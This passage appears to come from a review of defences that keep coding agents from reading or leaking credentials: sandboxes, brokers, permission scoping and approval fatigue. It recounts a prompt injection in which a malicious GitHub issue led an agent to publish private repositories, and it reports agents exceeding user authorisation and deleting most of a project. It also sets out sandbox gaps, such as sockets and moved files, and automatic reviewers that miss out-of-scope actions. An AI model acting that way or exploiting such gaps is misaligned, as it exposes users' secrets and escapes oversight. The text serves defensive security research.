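Even several scanners together miss some credentials. Gorijala assembled 194 credentials from the 113 leaking applications and tested nine scanners on them. The best scanner that examined only the programs' text found 36.6%, and the best that also examined their behaviour when run found 77.8%. All nine missed 27 of the credentials (13.9%). Claude Opus 4.7, a large language model that Gorijala used to help assemble the collection, had missed the same 27, and only a manual search found them. All the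 applications belonged to one organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

Agents also create text that secret scanners were not built to check. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), existing detectors look for secrets written as fixed strings in code. But a skill, a reusable package of instructions and code for an agent, can contain a credential in an ordinary sentence or print one while it runs.

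Scanning still improves a deny-list considerably. If the list covers 90% of copies and a scanner catches 86% of the rest, the share Gitleaks found in the test by Basak and colleagues, the two together cover 98.6%. For ten secrets with eight copies each, the chance of covering all 80 copies rises from 0.0002 to 0.32. If the scanner catches only 24% of the rest, the share Gitleaks found on CredData, the chance rises only to 0.002. Both estimates hold only if the scanner finds the copies the user forgot as often as it finds others. It probably finds them less often, because a password on a line by itself in an old text file is easy for a user to forget and hard for a scanner to recognise.

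## How default-deny designs work and what they leave to specify

In a default-deny design, the user specifies what the agent needs instead of listing the credentials it must not touch. Depending on the design, the user chooses folders, describes a task or decides what the agent may do with a key it never sees.

### Limits on writing and limits on reading

A coding agent's defaults can block writes but allow reads, as they do in Claude Code's sandbox. A build script in the sandbox can't change `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, but it can print the file's contents.

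One practical reason for this difference is that programs write to few places but read from many. Even a small build opens compilers, system libraries and package caches in different parts of the disk. Limiting writes to a short list of folders therefore breaks little, but doing the same for reads can stop the build from starting.

Limits on network access don't make up for unrestricted read access. Anthropic recommends network limits because they keep a compromised agent from sending files such as SSH keys to an attacker. But the harness passes each command's output to the model, so the model provider still receives any key that a command prints.

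The defaults also depend on which route the agent takes. The table shows the defaults Anthropic documents for Claude Code in Manual mode, where the user approves most changes.

| Route | Reading outside the project | Writing outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Asks | Asks |
| Shell commands, sandbox off | Runs `cat` and other read-only commands without asking | Asks |
| Shell commands, sandbox on | Allows, except where someone has denied it | Refuses, except in the temporary folder and folders the user has added |

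In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user, and Anthropic says the built-in tools read files outside the project without asking. A user who has seen Claude Code ask before opening a file in the home folder may not realise that `cat`, or the same tool in another mode, can read that file without asking.

Zhong and colleagues found that other products' file tools ranged from Gemini CLI's, which refused to read files outside the project, to Cursor's, which simply read them.

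Some products let the user hide particular files, but these settings may not cover the agent. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, quotes the documentation of two such products. In Cursor, the agent's terminal and MCP tools can still reach files listed in its ignore file. GitHub's content exclusion keeps files out of Copilot's completions and ordinary chat, but it does not work in the command-line version or in the editors' agent mode.

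### A view without the home folder

A restricted file view enforces default-deny by limiting which files exist for the agent's programs. On Linux, a tool such as Bubblewrap can give a program its own view of the folders, with the system folders read-only, the home folder empty, and the project and whatever else the build needs added back. A script that tries to open `~/.npmrc` finds no such file.

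*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a program that confines Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity. Each agent works on a copy of the project, and its changes reach the original only with the user's approval. The user can also give this approval in advance for an hour or so. Both versions of the program block writes by default, but only the Linux version hides the home folder.

| | macOS version | Linux version |
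|---|---|---|
| Reads in the home folder | Allowed, except for named credential locations | Refused, except for folders the program adds back |
| Reads elsewhere on the disk | Allowed, except for the same names | Mostly allowed |
| What someone has to list | Places that hold credentials | Places that the tools need |
| A token in a folder nobody thought of | Readable | Absent, if the folder is in the home folder and not inside one that the program adds back |

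The macOS version therefore restricts reading with a deny-list, which the operating system enforces. Zhao explains that compilers and other tools on a Mac read from too many places for an allow-list to be practical. The deny-list covers more than most users' lists, including the logins of several cloud tools and package managers, but it omits shell history, `~/.claude.json` and the project's `.env`.

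Zhao tested ten credential locations on each system. Nine were well-known, such as `~/.ssh/id_rsa` and `~/.npmrc`. The tenth was a key in a made-up folder, `~/custom_vault`, which represented a location nobody had anticipated. The agent's commands could not read any of the ten on either system.

On macOS, this result shows nothing about unanticipated locations, because the deny-list includes `custom_vault` along with the other nine. A key in `~/my_vault` would have been readable. The Linux version doesn't mention the folder anywhere, so its result supports the claim that it hides unknown credentials.

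An earlier Linux version had passed the same test because a configuration error hid the agent's own working folders, so the result showed nothing about credentials. Zhao found and reported the error. Sandbox tests should also check that the agent can still do its job inside the sandbox.

Zhao also reports that a sandbox like those of Claude Code and Codex stopped six of the ten reads. This figure is weak evidence of how the real products perform, because it comes from an imitation that blocks the SSH, AWS and GnuPG folders, which account for only three of the ten locations.

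Even the Linux version can still expose credentials in the home folder. It adds back the tools for the Rust language without the file that holds Rust's publishing token, but it also adds back the whole of `~/.local/share`, where many programs keep data and some keep logins. OpenCode, for example, has stored its users' API keys there. Allow-listing a folder exposes everything inside it, including files added later.

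The design also assumes that the agent uses only the file and shell tools that Aegis OS provides. Unless the user switches off the harness's own tools or a hook intercepts them, the agent can still use them to read the real home folder.

Users of Claude Code can build a similar view with its sandbox settings. An example from Anthropic denies reads of the whole home folder (`~/`) and then allows the current project (`.`). A newer setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, blocks sandboxed commands from reading home folders and attached drives without requiring users to write path rules. Both approaches leave system folders readable.

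The single dot is easy to get wrong because it means the project only in the project's own settings file. In the personal file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, it means the folder `~/.claude`. In *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, the German software company makandra advises readers to put such a block in the personal file. makandra's *Updated*, a notice about a revision of that page, shows that the list of exceptions begins with a dot, followed by two folders with programming tools.

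According to the current documentation, that dot does not open the project. Unless another line opens it, commands couldn't read the code they are supposed to build, but they could read Claude Code's own folder, which contains saved conversations. A user would quickly notice that the project was blocked but would get no sign that the conversations were exposed. The dot may have worked differently when makandra wrote the page.

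### Permissions computed for each task

An allow-list that stays the same across tasks has to include everything the agent might ever need. If software worked out the permissions for each task, the agent would hold only a few at a time, and the user would not have to write the list.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this idea on 600 invented office requests from six departments of a fictional company. Each request came with a list of the permissions it required, drawn from a set of fifteen that included reading a database and emailing someone outside the company.

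Suppose someone in Finance asks the agent to email last quarter's figures to an outside auditor. A fixed limit for the department removes permissions that Finance never needs. A classifier, a small language model trained for this job, then reads the request and predicts which of the remaining permissions the task requires. Finally, a short set of rules removes dangerous combinations of permissions. One rule normally forbids reading a database and sending outside email in the same task, but it exempts Finance because the company's policy describes such emails as part of the department's work. The agent receives the remaining permissions before it starts.

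Noyan trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested the system on the other 100. To measure the effect, Noyan scored each permission from one to three points by risk, so an agent holding all fifteen permissions had 31 points.

| What limits the agent | Share of the 31 points removed |
|---|---|
| Department limit only | 27.9% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% |
| Department limit and classifier | 84.4% |
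| All three steps | 84.4% |

The classifier accounted for most of the reduction. The 84.4% figure is relative to an agent with every permission, which is an easy baseline to beat, but the classifier also removed 78.3% of what the department limits had left in place.

The score is also flawed because it counts removing a permission the task needed as a success, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The errors are more informative. With the department limit and the classifier together, 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. An average of 4.85 points remained per task, of which only about half a point was for permissions the task did not need.

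Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, withheld something necessary less often than the trained classifier did at the same settings (11% of tasks versus 21%), but granted something unnecessary more often (42% versus 23%). Haiku 4.5 is now an old and small model, so a current one might well do better on both.

Before the tests, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and the classifier's precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged here over the fifteen kinds. No setting of either model met both conditions.

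Noyan attributes many of the remaining errors to permissions that are too broad. "Read a database" covers both a harmless product list and customers' personal data, so no classifier can grant one without the other. Permission to read a project folder has the same problem if the folder contains both source code and a `.env` file.

The results may not apply to coding agents. Predicting which of fifteen office permissions a request needs is much easier than predicting which files an agent must open to "fix the failing build". The classifier reads only the task description, so a malicious web page that the agent opens later can't change the decision. But if an attacker can influence the description, the classifier may grant too many permissions. Noyan used only legitimate requests and did not test this attack.

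With such a system, users don't have to write a list for each task, but people still had to write the company policy, define the fifteen permissions and set the department limits.

### Letting the agent use a key without reading it

A credential broker keeps the key outside the agent's environment. The user stores the key in the broker and specifies which service it is for. To use that service, the agent sends the broker a request without the key. The broker checks the request, adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. If no copy of the key remains in the agent's environment, an incomplete deny-list can't expose it.

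Developers have long used `ssh-agent`, a simple broker that holds the unlocked private SSH key and answers login challenges, so other programs can log in without reading the key file. Claude Code's cloud service uses a broker for GitHub. The agent runs on a separate virtual machine with a limited credential, and Anthropic says a proxy outside the machine exchanges that credential for the user's real GitHub token.

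In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker made by the company they work for. In September 2026 they ran code in the company's sandbox and searched for the key everywhere they could think of, including environment variables, twelve common file locations and the program's own view of its outgoing requests. They also sent requests to websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to check whether the broker was sending the key to the wrong place.

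All 16 checks matched the researchers' predictions. A request reached GitHub with a valid login, although the code that sent it contained no key and could not find the key anywhere. Neither the websites that repeat back requests nor an unrelated service received the key.

The other service they tried, a public source of economic data, rejected the request. The company's own researchers had set the broker to send the key in a request header, but the service expected it in the web address. The mistake exposed nothing, but it weakens half of the experiment because there is no evidence that the broker attached this key to any request. The evidence that a broker can send a key to the right place and withhold it everywhere else therefore comes from GitHub alone. The checks also didn't cover redirects, where a service passes a request on to a different address.

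With such a broker, the real key is still a string that works for anyone who steals it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes replacing such strings with a design adapted from passkeys, which let people log in to websites using a private key that never leaves their device.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program creates one key per agent and service inside the computer's security chip. The user signs a mandate that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take there, which of those actions need fresh approval and when the permission expires. For a routine request, the program checks the mandate and signs with the key. For a risky one, it first sends a description of that exact action to the user's phone.

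The harness, not the model, determines which service a signature is for, using the address of the live connection. If a malicious page tricks the model into contacting a fake GitHub, the program will have no key for that address, and the real GitHub would reject any signature made for it.

Nobody has built this system yet, so there are no measurements. Ganesan points out that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program is requesting a signature, so malware running under the same account might pose as the agent. Services would also have to accept the new signatures, and many still rely on simple keys. Ganesan cites an Astrix Security study of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

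### What a hidden key can still do

A broker prevents the agent from reading a key but not from misusing it. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, someone posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue followed the instructions in it, opened the user's private repositories and published their contents. The agent could do this without seeing the GitHub token because it had a tool that used the token on its behalf, and the token covered every repository the user could reach.

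Kenney and colleagues rated how much their broker reduces various risks, scoring each risk as likelihood times impact. The risk from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible because hiding a key doesn't reduce its permissions.

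The user therefore still has to decide what each key may do. Aegis OS, which includes a broker, shows how detailed these rules can be. In Zhao's example, the agent may use a GitHub token to read and post within one organisation's repositories and to look up the user's own account. The broker refuses everything else, including posting code publicly elsewhere on GitHub. It stopped all ten kinds of misuse that Zhao tried, but Zhao had designed both the attacks and the defence.

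Any useful permission also allows some misuse. An agent that may comment on issues can post the company's source code in a comment. Aegis OS scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but Zhao acknowledges that ordinary source code or a disguised key would get through. Claude Code's cloud service instead limits the possible damage by letting the agent push changes only to the branch it is working on.

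A hidden key can also remain usable when the user believes it is out of reach. Joshi (2026) warns in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a program can reach a key agent such as `ssh-agent` without reading any file, through its socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. makandra's settings deny the home folder, including `~/.ssh`, but also set `allowAllUnixSockets`, which opens every such socket to sandboxed commands. If `ssh-agent` is running, a command may therefore be able to use the SSH key that the file rules hide, at least for servers the network settings let it reach.

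The specification a broker requires is still easier to write than a list of credential locations. Developers usually know that a task involves GitHub and one repository, even if they don't know where the GitHub tool saved its token. But they have to write a specification for every service, and the agent can still read any old copies of a token on the disk unless a file rule covers them.

### Secrets inside what the agent may read

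The project folder is on every allow-list, and it often contains a `.env` file. Aegis OS copies the project for the agent. Zhao mentions leaving out bulky folders such as git's history but doesn't mention excluding `.env`, so the agent probably receives that file along with the code.

A user can add a narrower rule that denies `.env` inside the allowed project, but the sources disagree about whether it works. Suppose a sandbox configuration denies `~/`, allows `~/code/app` and denies `~/code/app/.env`. Anthropic's rule is that the narrower path takes precedence, so sandboxed commands can't read the file. Guidance that the University of Vermont updated in August 2026 says that an allow rule for reading always beats a deny rule, which would mean sandboxed commands can read it. The behaviour may have changed between versions, so the only safe course is to put a fake password in the file and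 check whether a sandboxed command can read it.

Even if the rule works, the project's own program may need to read `.env` to run, so the user wants to block the agent from reading the file without blocking the program. Roy, who uses Claude Code to develop a fluid-flow simulator, had the same problem with source code. Some of the simulator's files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but their contents must not go to the AI model's provider.

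Claude Code ran in a container that exposed only chosen folders, but this did not help because the protected files were inside the project. The agent starts the compiler under the same user account and in the same container, and none of the available controls can base a rule on which program is reading a file. The container can restrict access by account and folder, the permission rules by command and path, and the sandbox by path.

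Roy listed fifteen ways in which a protected file could reach the agent and worked out which controls would stop each one.

| Stopped by | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| Both the permission rules and the sandbox | 2 |
| The sandbox only | 7 |
| The permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The five open ways all use something the setup permits: the compiler, which can also print files; a build step; git's record of earlier versions; an MCP server; and a hook. Roy tried only two of the fifteen ways, and the rules blocked both. Roy derived the other thirteen results from documentation and reasoning, and no second person checked them. The table describes one setup, and the number of open ways doesn't measure how often an agent would use them.

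Adding rules did not solve the problem. Roy's deny-list protected only two paths, yet it grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The last revision only covered fifteen commands that Roy had already blocked for the protected folder but not for an individual protected file.

Roy's best option for an ordinary user is a file broker. The protected files belong to a second user account that the agent can't access. The agent submits its code, the second account builds the program using a fixed recipe, and the agent receives a filtered result. The filter determines what leaks, because a compiler's error message often quotes the line that caused it. The second account could also run a program that needs `.env` and return the output, but an error message that includes the database password would have to be filtered first.

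A permitted tool can also need its own login. The package manager npm reads its settings from `.npmrc`, which may also contain a publishing token. Allowing the agent to read the file exposes the token, but blocking the file may stop npm from working. Joshi suggests hiding only the credential, which requires software that knows the format of each tool's file.

Users can also run the tool outside the sandbox, where its login is available. One version of makandra's settings does this for `git` and for `glab`, a command-line tool for the code-hosting service GitLab. The page doesn't give the reason, but both tools often need saved logins. According to Anthropic, a command run this way has the user's full access, and a broad pattern covers everything the tool can do. An exception for `git *` therefore allows much more than logging in.

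Hiding files also has no effect on environment variables, which commands normally inherit. Claude Code's sandbox can remove variables before each command runs, but only those the user has listed, which makes this setting a deny-list. Joshi recommends removing every variable with a secret-sounding name. That would catch `API_KEY` but could easily miss `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password. Aegis OS clears all environment variables and gives the agent placeholders that its broker replaces with the real keys.

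Joshi's study shows how hard it is to apply even a simple rule everywhere. Joshi, who builds a harness called Crewroom, wrote down 30 decisions that any harness has to make, with tests for each. One requirement is to hide the places where login credentials are usually stored from shell commands and every built-in file tool, in every mode. Joshi reports that Crewroom does not meet this requirement.

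The study doesn't identify which route was open, presumably for security reasons, but its list of common failures includes built-in tools outside the sandbox, backup copies with slightly different names, and moving files. If the agent's commands can move files, the agent can move a login file to a permitted folder and read it there, so a limit on reading may depend on a limit on writing.

Joshi treats the usual places where logins are stored and a project's own secret files as separate problems. An earlier change to Crewroom hid both and broke ordinary projects. Joshi now recommends that a harness always hide the login locations, since they are the same for everyone, but leaves open whether an agent may read a project's `.env`. Allowing it exposes the passwords to any malicious text that steers the agent, and refusing it stops some work. The harness can't determine which matters more for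 a particular project, so the user has to decide even if the harness does everything else correctly.

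## What default-deny costs in blocked work and interruptions

Many users switch off default-deny because it blocks work they asked for or interrupts them too often, and it then no longer protects their credentials.

### Builds that need files nobody listed

Ordinary development uses files well outside the project folder. Zhong and colleagues mention programs that read the user's configuration files, package managers that write to shared folders, and users who work in several folders at once. A test suite may also start a browser or a database from elsewhere on the disk. Developers rarely know the full list, because their tools open these files without showing it and an update may change which ones they open. A user who writes an allow-list from memory will probably leave something out, and then the build fails.

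Some harnesses then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. This lets the build finish, but each offer is another interruption, and Zhong and colleagues write that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox. In one of their reports, a Cursor user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

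Rigid policies contributed to 130 of the 290 reports. Like the 41 reports of ill-fitting sandboxes, these cover controls that were too loose as well as too strict. The reports concern misuse of files, so they would not include a build that merely failed in a sandbox.

For estimating how often users switch protection off, usage data are better than the 80 reports that involved automatic approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

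### What strict limits do to success rates

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much work fails under restrictions. They gave 12 coding agents the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench under three levels of restriction. The strictest level allowed network access only to an approved list of sites, made the disk read-only outside a small workspace and removed administrator rights. The researchers did not tell the agents about the limits.

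Under the strictest level of restriction, the success rates of all 12 agents were 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower than with no restrictions, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. Another 32 were still possible, but only with a solution different from the benchmark's. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, so a user might not realise that a restriction had caused the failure.

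These losses are probably larger than they would be on a developer's laptop, because the unrestricted agents ran with administrator rights, which an agent on a laptop normally doesn't have. Removing those rights alone accounted for 15.3 of the 18.0 points GPT-5.6 Luna lost in total. Grok 4.5 lost 9.0 points that way and only 7.1 under the strictest level. But the file restrictions limited only writing. A design that hides the home folder also limits reading, and builds read from many more places than they write to. The experiment doesn't show how large the resulting loss would be.

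### Approval fatigue

A harness can avoid blocking useful work by asking the user about each doubtful action. But people who answer the same question dozens of times a day stop reading it, which is known as approval fatigue. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

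Salerno and colleagues also surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. That makes sense for source code, where a bad edit does more damage than reading the file, but with credentials reading is the greater risk because nobody can undo it. The survey also found that 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, but this only helps if they recognise that a requested file is sensitive.

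Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share was lowest, at 21%, for reading secrets or other sensitive files, which suggests that developers take such requests more seriously when they know what the file is.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the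 answers are self-reported, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### The 93% approval rate

Writers on approval fatigue often cite the figure that users approve 93% of permission requests. Salerno and colleagues repeat it, as do Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. It comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which states it in one sentence and doesn't break it down by kind of request. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a higher figure, 97%.

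A high approval rate does not show that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. A careful user refuses those five and another 65 that are harmless but unhelpful, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task. A careless user who approves all five dangerous requests and refuses 70 unhelpful ones has the same approval rate, 93%.

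Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and only 3% of permission requests. But a plan covers a whole piece of work and gives the user much more to disagree with, so this comparison doesn't settle whether users approve permission requests reflexively either.

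A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. Overall approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habit, but they could not rule out that the agents' code had improved, which would justify approving more of it.

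Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a test environment, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

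This is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 93%. But the testers weren't risking their own code or passwords, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous request appeared, the decline may also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic also published the result to justify switching its users to automatic review. Still, even if people caught three times as many of these commands on their own machines, they would miss more than half.

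### Letting a model answer the requests

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they can neither inspect nor control very well. Anthropic now favours the reviewer. Its auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans since August 2026, although users can change it. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. The tester had refused only six of the commands it let through.

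Auto mode does less well on actions that are not obviously dangerous. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier account, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In exchange, auto mode interrupted little, blocking 0.4% of harmless actions.

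*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher miss rates. The automatic reviewers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of the 143 actions that were outside the user's authorisation, mainly because 132 of those actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools returned. A reviewer can't enforce a team's rule against touching a certain server on weekdays, for example, if nobody has written it down.

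When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rates for those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. Automatic review therefore reduces interruptions, but users still have to specify what is off limits.

According to Anthropic, the reviewer does not check reads through the built-in file tools, so the 89% figure does not measure whether auto mode would stop an agent from using those tools to open a file of credentials.

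### Asking about the file instead of the command

YoloFS, the experimental filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, still prompts the user, but the prompt is about the file a program is trying to open. YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the disk, so it detects each access regardless of which command caused it.

Each of the user's rules gives a file or folder one of five settings: allow everything, allow reading but not writing, allow reading but ask before writing, ask about everything, or deny everything. A file without a rule takes the setting of the nearest folder above it that has one. A few broad rules can therefore cover the whole disk, with narrower rules for exceptions.

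If the setting is "ask", YoloFS pauses the program when it tries to open the file. The user sees the program's name, the file's path, and whether the access is a read or a write. The user can answer for this access only or save the answer as a rule in the project's settings file, which also applies in later sessions. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the access. The agent cannot answer its own requests or change the rules.

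Suppose a user starts with three rules: the whole disk (`/`) is read-only, the home folder (`~`) is set to "ask", and the project (`~/code/app`) is set to "allow". The agent runs a build, and one of the project's third-party libraries contains a malicious build script.

| What the build tries to read | Nearest rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `~/code/app/src/main.rs` | `~/code/app`: allow | The build continues |
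| `/usr/lib/libssl.so` | `/`: read-only | The build continues |
| `~/.cargo/config.toml`, the settings of Rust's package tool | `~`: ask | The build pauses. The user allows the access and saves the answer |
| `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | `~`: ask | The build pauses. The user refuses and saves the answer |
| `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, in the next build | `~/.ssh/id_rsa`: deny | YoloFS refuses without asking |

A build script's request to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa` is plainly suspicious, unlike a request to approve `cargo build`. The SSH folder inherits the "ask" setting from the home folder, so a user who didn't think of it beforehand gets a prompt instead of a silent leak.

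Saved answers also work better for files than for commands. Zhong and colleagues show Codex wrapping a simple text replacement in a long command, then offering not to ask again about `sed -i`. Accepting would let `sed` edit any file, whereas a rule for a path permits access only to that path.

Still, a tired user can save a rule that is too broad. After several questions about `~/.cargo`, the user may be tempted to allow the whole folder, but Rust's package tool also keeps its publishing token there, so the permission would cover the token too. A saved rule also stays in force after the task that needed it ends. Parkinson and colleagues propose permissions that expire automatically and cost the agent more the more access it already has, but they have not tested the idea.

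The project's own `.env` is also unprotected in this example, because it inherits "allow" from the project folder. When an agent works unattended, YoloFS in effect becomes a strict default-deny design, so the build may fail.

### What the YoloFS test measured

Zhong and colleagues compared Claude Code with and without YoloFS on 112 file tasks. Each task was a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting something inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link. Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it.

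| Where the file was | Interactions per task with YoloFS | Interactions per task without YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 0 | 0.8 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Reached through a symbolic link | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Most of the reduction in interruptions came from inside the project, where YoloFS doesn't prompt the user because it holds back all changes until the user reviews them. Outside the project, where most credentials are, it prompted almost as often as Claude Code did alone. The count includes only the points where the agent could not continue without the user, so it leaves out the final review.

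In the same test, a stricter policy did not always mean fewer interruptions. Codex also needed 0.4 interactions per task, using a sandbox that prompted the user only when a command had to run outside it, and it completed every task. Gemini CLI, the strictest about files outside the project, completed only 75% of the tasks and still needed 2.2 interactions per task, partly because it kept retrying after refusals. But Gemini CLI ran a different model, so its policy may not explain the whole gap.

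In the test, a program answered the requests instead of a person. It always chose "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again", so it would have approved a request to read an SSH key. The result therefore measures how often YoloFS interrupts someone who agrees to everything, not whether people would refuse the right requests. Seeing `~/.ssh/id_rsa` in a request should help them, but nobody has tested by how much.

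The tasks were also much simpler than real work. A build can open files in many parts of the home folder, so the first build under YoloFS might trigger many questions. The agents date from early 2026, before Anthropic made auto mode the default, so the 0.9 figure no longer reflects what a typical new user of Claude Code sees.

### What a fair comparison would measure

A deny-list, a strict default-deny design and a design that asks on access fail in different ways, so comparing them requires at least four measures. The first is how many secrets the agent's side reads, which researchers could measure by placing fake keys in the home folder, the project, logs and old copies, and recording every access. The other three are the number of tasks completed, the number of requests shown to the user, and the number of wrong approvals, in which the user grants access to a secret the task did not need.

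Leaving out any of these measures would favour one of the designs. A deny-list never asks for approval, so it can't lead to wrong approvals, but it may expose every secret its author forgot to list. A strict default-deny design could expose no secrets by blocking nearly all work. *MetaPermit* (2026), which tests a permission system for agents, accounts for this by reporting the share of cases that are both secure and complete. This measure is useful, but it doesn't count interruptions. A design that asks the user when the agent tries to access something might do well on secrets and tasks while the study's participants are fresh, but much worse after they have seen 50 requests.

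The comparison would therefore have to last long enough for people to get tired, and let them change the settings. If half the participants switch off the strict design on the second day, the secrets they expose afterwards should count against that design. The comparison should also measure what participants do instead of asking how safe they feel. In Yan's experiment, people reported high control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

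No study from 2026 appears to have made all four measurements for coding agents and real credential files. The closest studies each cover part of the problem.

| Study | Secrets exposed | Tasks completed | Requests shown | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, YoloFS test | No | Yes | Yes | No, a program approved everything |
| Davidovich and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
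| Anthropic, planted commands | No | No | Only to see whether people became less careful | Yes |
| Yan | Bank transactions and private messages, but no credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yan's experiment comes closest, since it covers all four in some form, but for errands rather than coding. It also compared different designs. Most of its self-written rules were "ask" rules, so it can't show how a list of forbidden folders would compare with an empty home folder or with a question about each file.
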